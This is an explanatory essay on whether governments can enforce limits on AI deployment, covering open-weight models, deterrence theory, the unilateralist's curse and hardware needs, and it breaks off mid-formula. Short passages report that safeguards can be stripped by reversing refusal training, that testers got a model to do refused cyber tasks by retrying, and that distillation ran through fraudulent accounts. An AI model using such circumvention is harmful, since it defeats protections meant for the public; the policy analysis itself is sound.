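# Can Governments Regulate AI Deployment When Many Actors Can Build and Run It?

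## What does it mean to say that AI deployment cannot be regulated?

AI regulation consists of binding rules that public bodies set for artificial intelligence. Some rules apply to the companies that train AI systems. Others apply to deployment, which means making a system available or using it. Limits on deployment include a ban on letting software alone reject job applicants and an order to take a dangerous system off the market. People disagree about whether governments can enforce such limits, because companies, states and private individuals can increasingly obtain capable AI without permission. Sceptics conclude that governments have legal authority over AI use but mostly cannot enforce it.

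The dispute arises because some AI models can be used only over the internet, while others can be downloaded. In 2026 a US government order took two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, offline, part of a policy whose reversals sent mixed signals, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could comply because its customers had only sent requests to the models over the internet and had no copies of their own. In the same year the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 as a file that anyone could download. Moonshot can stop offering the file, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, even if a government orders it to.

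### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings called weights. These numbers determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Given an input *x*, such as a question, the model computes an output *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *w* stands for the weights. To train the model, the developer repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs, with the weights held fixed.

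Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the trained system to answer one person's question (inference) takes a tiny fraction of that computing power (compute). Training produces a file of numbers that its holder can copy for almost nothing.

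With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Customers reach the model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can read the requests, filter the answers, refuse a customer or shut the service down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such models are hard to regulate because people can run and adapt them without depending on any central provider.

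A developer can offer the same model weights both for download and through a cloud service. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this with two models called gpt-oss, releasing them for download and through Microsoft's cloud at the same time. Microsoft can close a cloud customer's account, but neither company can control a copy on a machine with no internet connection. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on isolated classified networks with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. Anyone else who downloads the weights can also run them offline without dealing with OpenAI.

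Open-weight models therefore come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts it. Legislators have already run into this problem with S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most capable models to certify safety measures, including monitoring and duties after release. The governor vetoed it in 2024. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) explains that no open-weight model at the frontier, the highest level of capability at the time, could have met these terms, because the developer cannot enforce safeguards, repair the copies or prevent harmful uses after publication.

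Open-weight models are often only partly open, since developers publish the weights but keep the training data and much of the code private. Outsiders can then run the model and retrain it for new purposes, a process called fine-tuning, but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Running a model also requires hardware. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of many models on an ordinary computer, as Gomes notes, but the largest models need expensive servers. Among the ten most downloaded text models on the repository Hugging Face in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others.

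### Developer, deployer and user

A rule has to apply to someone, and an AI system usually involves several parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it to others or uses it inside an organisation, and the user gives it tasks. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, much as in an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model company is the developer, the shop is the deployer and the customer is the user. If the chatbot gives false information about refunds, a regulator can go to the shop, which can be located and has a reputation to protect. If the chatbot produces instructions for a weapon, the regulator may look instead to the developer, who chose the model's safeguards.

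One person can also hold all three roles. Someone who downloads a model, fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards and runs it at home has changed, supplied and used the product, with no company in between to keep records or refuse service. The report also finds it unclear who should answer for the result when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

### Legal and effective authority

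Legal authority is the recognised right of a public body to set a binding rule, whether or not anyone obeys it. Effective authority is the practical ability to make the rule change what people do. A parliament can create legal authority with a vote, but effective authority requires evidence, staff and someone within reach whom the regulator can stop or fine.

Governments can pass AI rules without being able to check whether developers comply. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) have extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. But regulators rely on developers to report how much computation they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had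 an independent technical way to verify a reported figure or detect an undeclared training run.

American export controls, which require a government licence before advanced AI chips go to certain countries, have a similar weakness. They depend on officials being able to tell who is using a chip after its sale, notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country, and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power online. Ansari observes that the controls provide none of these abilities. This is evidence of weak verification, not of widespread disobedience, since a large company may report honestly because it has much to lose from lying. But a regulator cannot infer that companies are complying just because the rule exists.

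Governments can also influence deployment without a binding rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release because developers have agreed to it. No statute compels them, which is a weakness because a developer can withdraw.

Borders also make rules harder to enforce. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may legislate about some conduct abroad, such as conduct that causes harm at home, but its police cannot make arrests or seize computers in another country without that country's consent. It has to act on what is within its own territory, such as a foreign firm's local office, bank account or customers. Özcan and colleagues describe a private rule that met this obstacle. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, and Chinese military users allegedly ignored it. A licence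 is a contract and carries less force than a statute, but American inspectors would also have needed China's consent to enforce a statute in a Chinese laboratory.

Even at home, governments often act through companies. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) describes the leading AI firms as having "infrastructural power", private authority outside the state that comes from controlling AI's technical foundations. This power can frustrate a regulator, but it can also help one, because a government that can command a firm gains leverage over everyone who depends on it. A chokepoint is a supplier or service that many actors need and that a government can command. Much of the disagreement about AI regulation is about how many chokepoints exist and how long they will last.

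### What a limit can achieve

People who argue about whether a limit "works" often have different results in mind. The most demanding result is prevention, which means that the forbidden use does not happen.

A limit may instead delay the spread of a capability. According to AISI, open-weight models trail the best closed ones in their ability to find and exploit software flaws, and while the gap lasts, defenders with access to the closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers obtain similar abilities without the safeguards. The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is called an adaptation period, and it gives lasting protection only if defenders use it to make repairs.

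Reduction means that fewer people do the forbidden thing, or that they do it less often or less well, because the limit makes it harder, more expensive or riskier. A useful measure is the evasion rate, the share of covered actors who break the limit without being stopped. This rate can differ sharply between groups under the same law. Auditors visit hospitals and banks, so these institutions have less room to evade the limit than an anonymous person with a laptop.

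A limit that fails to stop an act can also determine who is held responsible for it. Courts can punish a fraudster who used AI and order compensation for the victim. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, companies that deploy modified models are liable for defective products, as Gomes notes. Penalties may also deter others, though mainly those who expect to be caught.

### The sceptical argument

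The case against effective regulation has a simple structure:

1. Many actors can obtain capable AI models, either by building them or by getting hold of models that others have built.
2. No public authority can reach all of these actors.
3. A limit that misses some of the actors fails.
4. Therefore public authority over AI deployment is nominal: governments have legal authority without effective authority.

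There is good evidence that access is spreading. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported from AISI's research that in August 2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* took Kimi K3 as a sign that the general gap may now be measured in quarters of a year. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, spreads abilities even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Still, the ways to "obtain" a model differ greatly in what they require, since downloading a finished model takes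 an internet connection, while distillation needs a teacher model that someone else has already paid to train.

Gomes argues that digital files are so easy to copy and move across borders that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain open-weight models by restricting them alone. Restriction may also push people from cloud services, where a provider can monitor use, to private machines, where nobody can. A government would then be unable to see some of the activity it meant to control.

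Access and reach do not by themselves show that AI deployment cannot be regulated. The argument also depends on the claim that a limit fails if it misses some actors, and "fails" could mean two things. If it means that the limit does not prevent every forbidden use, the claim is true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow, because a limit that delays a use, reduces it or leads to punishment for it has still changed what people do, and effective authority consists in doing that. If "fails" means that the limit achieves nothing, the conclusion does follow, but the claim is then a strong factual one that the sceptic has to show for each kind of limit.

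### Mueller's version

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is sceptical for a different reason. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a loose name for applications of computing rather than a separate technology. These applications depend on an ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software distributed around the world. No clear line divides the applications that count as AI from the rest, so a government that wanted to govern AI as such would have to govern data, chip production, the internet, cloud services and software together. No state has supreme authority over that ecosystem, and states compete for power within it. Mueller concludes that proposals to govern AI tend to be unworkable, to demand an extraordinary concentration of power, or both.

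Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, has applied this reasoning to Anthropic's June 2026 statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of frontier models. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) responds with a passage the group had already published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. The passage argues that a pause would need every government and every firm in the industry to take part. Rival powers would not trust one another to stop or open their most advanced systems to foreign inspectors, and each would gain by continuing while the others held back. Even if inspectors could catch a violation, nobody could force a powerful state to comply. A successful pause would also involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Anthropic had acknowledged the coordination problem and promised research on the systems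 that a credible pause would require. The group answered that the obstacle is getting rival states to commit to such systems, and that knowing what to build is easier.

This is a serious argument against a global pause, but it applies only partly to limits on deployment. A city can ban its own police from using face recognition without any other country's agreement. Mueller argues that "AI governance" is simply digital governance, and that the problems people blame on AI appeared earlier in the history of computing and the internet. He does not claim that law is powerless over computing, and his view leaves room for rules on data, platforms or fraud that never mention AI.

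The claim that no line separates AI from computing in general is also disputed. Supporters of compute governance, whose reasoning Ansari sets out, argue that training a frontier model requires large, power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, advanced chips that governments can withhold, and a measurable amount of computation. If they are right, a government could control a small part of computing and leave the rest alone. But the more that useful models run on ordinary machines, the stronger Mueller's objection becomes, because controlling AI would then mean controlling almost everyone's computer.

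### What would test the argument

The claim about access depends on who can build or run a capable model without permission, and on whether controlling chips can stop people from running a copied model.

The claim about reach needs testing against different kinds of actor, because a government might reach some easily and others hardly at all. These include a provider ordered to withdraw a hosted model, holders of weights that are already public, organisations that use AI in their business, scattered individuals who use AI to make sexual images of real people, and companies that can move to a more lenient country.

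Whether a limit fails when it misses some actors depends partly on how much evasion it can withstand, which is a quantitative question. It also depends on a value judgment about whether a policy that only delays or reduces a harm is worth its drawbacks. Governments' authority over AI deployment exists only in name if all three claims hold together for every important kind of actor and use, including hospitals as well as people who download models anonymously.

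## How much evasion can a limit survive?

Every law misses some of the people it applies to. If a limit on AI fails whenever some actors escape it, then laws against theft, tax evasion and speeding fail too. The sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that evasion does more damage to AI rules than to other rules. For some AI rules, the kind of harm at stake is such a reason.

### How much obedience law needs

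The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, held that a legal order is valid, or binding, only while its rules are "by and large effective", meaning that people generally obey them and courts generally apply them. A legal order needs this effectiveness to stay valid, but effectiveness is not the reason people ought to obey. A single rule also stays valid when people occasionally break it. Kelsen even thought that a rule must be possible to break, since it would be meaningless to command what the laws of nature already guarantee.

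In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished more sharply between a single rule and the whole system. A rule is valid if it passes the tests that officials use to identify law, such as enactment by parliament. It can remain valid even if people usually disobey it, unless those tests include a rule that long-ignored laws lapse. The system as a whole, however, needs citizens to generally obey its valid rules, from whatever motive, and officials to accept the tests as a common standard.

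Hart's student Joseph Raz held that a legal system exists "if and only if it is in force". Thomas Adams, in *The Efficacy Condition*, takes Raz to mean that the law must be able to control the population it applies to. Raz also thought it a mistake to count only obedience to duties, because people's use of legal powers, such as the power to make contracts, also matters to a system's existence. None of the three philosophers required universal obedience. Adams notes that a motorway's speed limit still exists even though many drivers ignore it.

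Kelsen thought that a single rule can lose its validity if nobody ever obeys or applies it (desuetude), but he set no threshold between exceptional violation and total neglect. Hart thought a rule could remain valid however many people disobeyed it. So a ban that 60% of companies ignored would still be law on Hart's account and probably on Kelsen's, but a government couldn't use either account to judge whether the ban was doing any good.

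Adams adds that a law may be effective among only part of the population it claims to govern. While Yap, in Micronesia, was under American trusteeship, it had a legal code copied from the United States. The code governed how the government ran and much of life in the capital, but most other people on the islands hardly knew what it contained. An AI rule could similarly bind banks and hospitals but have no effect on anonymous programmers.

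Kelsen counted a rule as effective if people obey it or if courts punish those who do not, whereas Hart looked only to obedience. Adams sides with Kelsen, arguing that imprisoning so many people does not make American law ineffective. He also counts a rule as effective if it merely can be enforced. This is a reasonable test of whether a legal system exists, but it treats punishment as a full substitute for obedience. Punishment would not be enough for a government trying to stop an engineered pandemic, because the disease would have spread by the time of the trial.

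### When a penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) asked "how many offenses should be permitted". Zero is rarely the best answer, because police, courts and prisons cost money. To find the best number, he assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the simplest form of the condition. Let *g* be the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of punishment and *f* the penalty. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk will offend if *g* is greater than *p* × *f*, the expected penalty. To deter that person, a government needs

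*p* × *f* > *g*, or equivalently *f* > *g* / *p*.

Suppose a company could make $1 million by selling a banned AI service and faces a 5% chance of punishment. To make the sale unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed $1 million / 0.05 = $20 million. A $10 million fine is ten times the gain, but its expected cost is only $500,000, so the company still comes out $500,000 ahead on average. If the chance of punishment rose to 50%, any penalty above $2 million would be enough.

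The *p* in this condition is the chance of suffering the penalty, which is lower than the chance of being noticed. If investigators identify half of all offenders but can prosecute and collect from only a tenth of those, *p* is 5%. For an anonymous user, it may be far lower. If *p* is one in 10,000, deterring the same $1 million offence would take a penalty of more than $10 billion.

Fines also deter less when offenders cannot pay them in full. If a company's total assets, including what it earned from the banned service, come to $2 million, a court can fine it $20 million but the company can lose only $2 million, so the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50% to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell show that prison can make up for fines that offenders cannot pay. But a government can imprison only people it can identify and take into custody, which rules out anonymous users and usually offenders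 who stay in uncooperative countries. A foreign company with no local staff, assets or customers can ignore a fine of any size.

Governments cannot fully make up for a low chance of punishment by raising the penalty. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that offenders usually responded more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, so a 5% chance of a $20 million fine deters them less than a 50% chance of a $2 million fine, although the expected penalty is the same. But those studies covered crimes such as burglary and robbery in the 1960s, and a cautious corporate board might be deterred more by the larger, less likely fine.

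Polinsky and Shavell argue that even a government with ample powers should let some violations happen. If enforcement is strict enough that the expected fine equals the harm an offence does, the people who are just barely deterred would gain about as much from offending as others would lose. If the government then relaxes enforcement slightly, these people offend, society loses almost nothing overall, and the government saves money on inspectors. This argument counts offenders' gains as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers reject this for certain kinds of conduct, and that if those gains aren't counted, the best policy would deter more offences, perhaps all of them.

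### Harms that add up

In Becker's model, the function *H*(*O*) gives the total harm from *O* offences. How much evasion a limit can survive depends largely on how this total changes as the number of offences grows. In the simplest case, every offence does the same amount of harm, so the total is proportional to the number of offences.

Suppose 200 employers each use software that wrongly rejects 100 job applicants a year, and a government bans the practice. If 95% of the employers comply, wrongful rejections fall from 20,000 a year to 1,000. The ban has a large effect, sparing 19,000 applicants a year, even though ten employers still break the law and 1,000 applicants a year still suffer for it.

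The calculation assumes that all the employers are equally harmful, but those with the most to gain from evasion are the hardest to deter and may also do the most harm. If the ten evaders were large firms responsible for 40% of the wrongful rejections, 95% compliance would remove only 60% of the harm. Evaders may also win business from companies that obey. A regulator who reports only the share of companies that comply can therefore badly overstate what a rule has achieved.

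Harm can also fall by a larger percentage than the number of offences. Becker thought it plausible that each additional offence does more damage than the one before. A few fake comments in a public consultation are a nuisance, for example, but a large number can make the consultation useless. If harm grew with the square of the number of offences, the remaining 5% of offences would do only 0.25% of the original harm.

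### When one violation is enough

For other harms, the first violation does nearly all the damage. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have released rabbits there. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought in a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. It made no difference that everyone else had held back. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model is similar, since one publisher can supply the whole world.

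Suppose that *n* actors could each commit such a violation, and that each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others. One actor complies with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them comply with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of actors | Each violates with probability 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
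| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 1% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 87% | 10% |

The 95% compliance that removed most of the harm in the hiring example is almost useless here if there are 200 actors. To keep the chance of any violation at 10%, each actor's probability of violating would have to be only about 0.05%, or roughly one in 1,900. Fines are unlikely to deter 200 varied actors that reliably, when some of them are abroad.

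Reducing the number of actors greatly lowers the risk. With five actors instead of 200, each could have a 2% chance of violating the limit and the chance of at least one violation would still be about 10%. This is the main reason chokepoints matter so much in AI policy, and why it is important to know how many actors can build or run a dangerous model.

Other barriers can prevent a violation from leading to disaster. Someone who obtains a dangerous model may still lack the materials or skill to use it, or the police may intervene. Suppose that only one violation in 100 gets past these barriers. With 200 actors and a 5% violation rate, the chance of disaster then falls from near certainty to about 10%, because each actor's chance of causing one is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. A limit that some actors evade can therefore be worth having alongside other barriers, provided that they do not all fail for the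 same reason.

The chance of at least one violation also grows over time. If it is 10% in any one year, it reaches 19% over two years and 65% over ten. A limit of this kind may give defenders time to adapt without protecting anyone permanently.

### When actors influence one another

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one actor's choice gives no information about another's. But real actors read the same news, use the same tools and watch their competitors. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted to break the rule, but in the tenth a new tool makes evasion easy and each actor has a 50% chance of violating. Each actor's overall probability is still 5% a year. For 200 actors, though, the chance of at least one violation in a given year is about 10%, compared with over 99.99% under independence. In the year when evasion is easy, about 100 of them violate.

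For harms that add up, this correlation leaves the average unchanged at ten violators a year, although the harm now arrives in rare, large bursts. When a single violation is enough to cause the harm, correlated behaviour makes that harm less likely than the formula suggests. If all 200 actors always made the same choice, the risk would be only 5%.

Behaviour can also be linked in the opposite direction. A company may break a ban because its competitors obey it and leave the market open to it. Suppose that exactly one of 20 companies defects each year, and that each is equally likely to do so. Each company still has a 5% chance of violating, but a violation is now certain, compared with a 64% chance if they acted independently. If companies instead copy the first violator, the total number of violations rises but the chance of a first one stays the same.

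Actors also differ in *q*. If 199 actors each have a 0.05% chance of violating the limit and one determined actor has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one violation is about 55%, nearly all of it due to the determined actor. When one violation is enough to defeat the limit, regulators gain more from finding that actor than from making the other 199 slightly more compliant.

### The unilateralist's curse

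People can break such a limit without bad motives. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action that would do more harm than good. Each agent estimates the action's value with some random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. Only one agent needs to act, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, and the more agents there are, the further that estimate tends to be above the true value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

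In their model the action has a true value *V*, and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a distribution *F*. The chance that a given agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good is *q* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is again 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with 20.

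Penalties may do little to deter someone who breaks a rule out of conviction. In 1979 staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was dangerous. In Becker's terms, the satisfaction of doing the right thing is part of the gain *g* from breaking the rule, and for a convinced person it can outweigh a very large fine. A developer who believes that everyone should have access to a powerful model could reason the same way.

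Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than they would on their own judgement alone. They could pool their information, take a majority vote, or defer to existing laws while continuing to disagree with them. In the model, majority voting comes close to the best possible result. But the remedy works only if everyone adopts it, and national law solves only part of the problem. If each country decides for itself, the one with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it, so the curse reappears among governments.

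Critics doubt that the curse matters much in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to find such dangers. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and said future AI combined all three. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, have often done great good, and that the pressure to conform is already strong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour such people, but suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures.

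A reader commenting on the essay objects that the theory of the curse assumes all the actors seek the common good, when often they do not. This limits the theory, but the chance of at least one violation is still 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> whether the actors are idealists, profit-seekers or criminals, as long as they choose independently.

### Which limits can tolerate evasion

Limits on automated hiring, lending and medical decisions can still be useful despite a good deal of evasion, because each violation prevented spares particular people harm. Most of the actors are identifiable organisations with premises and assets, so a realistic penalty can outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. If a fifth of them evaded it, the regulator would have a serious problem, but the rule would still protect most of the people it covers unless the evaders were unusually large.

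A ban on AI-made sexual images of real people does real good even if it only halves the number of images across a country, because each image adds to the total harm. But it may not protect a particular victim, since one classmate with the right software can be enough to cause the harm, even if 95% of the other pupils comply.

The sceptic's premise is closest to true for limits meant to stop one actor from harming very large numbers of people, such as a ban on releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. When many independent actors could violate these limits and little else would prevent a violation from leading to disaster, the limits can work only if there is almost no evasion. Their chance of working therefore depends heavily on whether the number of capable actors is closer to five or to 200.

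## Who can build or run a capable model without permission?

Hundreds of millions of people can use a capable AI model, but probably only a few dozen companies could train one from scratch. A limit may therefore have to bind a few dozen actors or millions, depending on what it forbids. Nearly all of these actors rely on somebody else's model, chips or computers, though the sceptical argument treats them as independent. Some need that help only once, when they download a model.

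The table lists five ways to obtain a capable model. Nobody counts how many actors could use each one, so those numbers are rough guesses.

| Form of access | Cost | Hardware | Skills | Actors able to do it | Whose cooperation they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model | Free, or a few dollars per million tokens | Phone or laptop | None | Hundreds of millions or more | The provider, for every request |
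| Running downloaded weights | Nothing extra for a small model on a laptop; roughly $100,000 to $1.5 million for Kimi K3 | Laptop to server cluster | Basic computing to server administration | Millions for small models, thousands for the largest | The publisher, once; for large models, also a chip seller or cloud company |
| Modifying weights | Little more than running them, for light changes | The same, or hundreds of chips for full retraining | Machine learning | Hundreds of thousands for small models, hundreds for the largest | The same as for running them |
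| Distilling another model | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars for the data, plus training | Training cluster | Research team | Dozens to hundreds | The stronger model's provider, knowingly or not, while collecting data |
| Training from scratch | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Thousands of chips or more | Large research team | Dozens | Chip suppliers and data centres, until training ends |

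### Using a hosted model

Providers usually charge software developers by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. K3's successor costs $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million received, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Sending it a 100,000-word book would cost about 27 cents.

These customers have few providers of closed models to choose from. The newsletter Interconnects AI counted four substantial ones in its review of 2025. An open-weight model can have many hosts. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights, which would let other organisations host the model. A customer turned away by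 one host could then try another, so a government that wanted to cut the customer off would have to reach every host.

### Running downloaded weights

Whether someone can run a model on their own hardware depends mainly on memory. The space that the weights take up, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of its K3 model, lists 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits per weight. The weights therefore take up at least 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. A common type of accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, holds 141 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least ten of them (1,400 / 141 ≈ 9.9).

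The real requirement is higher because MXFP4 stores an extra scaling number for each small block of weights, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Users in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page put the download at about 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 12 accelerators. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. If this adds a quarter to the memory needed, as one user suggested, the total comes to 14. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight of its newer GB300 chips, which have about twice as much memory each.

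K3 contains 896 sub-networks called experts but uses only 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts. A computer that kept most of the experts on disk would run the model very slowly.

The users' estimates of the hardware cost vary widely. One priced 22 new 80-gigabyte accelerators, an older type, at $550,000 to $660,000, and another expected a complete cluster to cost $1 million to $1.5 million. A third recommended linking 16 small desktop machines for about $100,000, but had not yet got K3 running on them. Renting is much cheaper for short periods. If an accelerator cost $3 an hour, 14 would cost about $1,000 a day. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could therefore run K3, but it would have to buy the hardware from a seller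 or rent it from a cloud company, which could ask who the customer is.

People can run small models on their own computers. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has about 21 billion weights, also mostly in four-bit form, and takes up a little over 10 gigabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can run it offline. K3 is more than 130 times as large and far more capable, but small models improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that pace continues, restricting large clusters will delay private use of a new ability by about a year.

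### Modifying the weights

One way to modify a model is to compress it further. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* reduces K3 to about 2.5 bits per weight, which would shrink it to roughly 875 gigabytes. By the same minimum calculation, it would then need seven accelerators instead of ten. Compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* also describes storage on Hugging Face as its makers' main bottleneck, so people who share modified models may still depend on a large website.

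Most people who can run a model can also fine-tune it, if they know some machine learning. Some methods keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. Retraining every weight takes far more hardware. Standard methods for doing so need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer also stores how each weight should change and a running average of earlier changes. For K3 that would be 45 terabytes, or about 320 accelerators.

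AISI notes that someone with a model's weights can often easily remove its safeguards by reversing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When it occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, they tried again a few times until it complied.

### Distilling another model

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains another model, the student, on its answers. The developer can also have the stronger model write practice problems or grade the student's attempts. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of that company's terms of service.

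In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

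Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the underlying records. It also has an interest in the findings, because it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that the findings are meant to defend.

Even at this scale, distillation supplies only a small part of the text a model learns from. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* reports that K3's predecessor was initially trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many. Distillation adds particular skills, such as programming, to a model that has already learned language from other text. At $20 per million tokens, the current price of Claude Opus 5.5's output, the 32 billion tokens would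 cost about $640,000, which is very cheap if they replace months of research.

A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build the teacher model, and the provider may cut off the developer's access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rule that slowed the leading companies would probably slow such followers as well, even in countries the rule did not cover. But a student model keeps what it has learned if the teacher goes offline, and its developer can train it further until it is better than the teacher.

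#### The allegation about Kimi K3

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the distillation claim, saying that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, which would have left only 15 days to train a new frontier model. Several AI experts objected that officials had given no evidence and that a model's outputs are not copyrighted (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

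Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, since a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model in days. Moonshot may also have had more time than the reply suggests. Figures in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) imply that Fable 5 was first available on 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch, though the government's order took it offline for a time. The reply also doesn't address earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of distilling.

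Test scores don't show how much of K3's ability came from Fable 5 either. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Fable 5 at finding information on the web (91.2 to 88.0) but lost on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam (43.5 to 53.3). A plain copy would be unlikely to beat Fable 5 on any test, but Moonshot could have distilled some skills and developed others itself, and outsiders can't tell which without the account records.

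### Training from scratch

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model at

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

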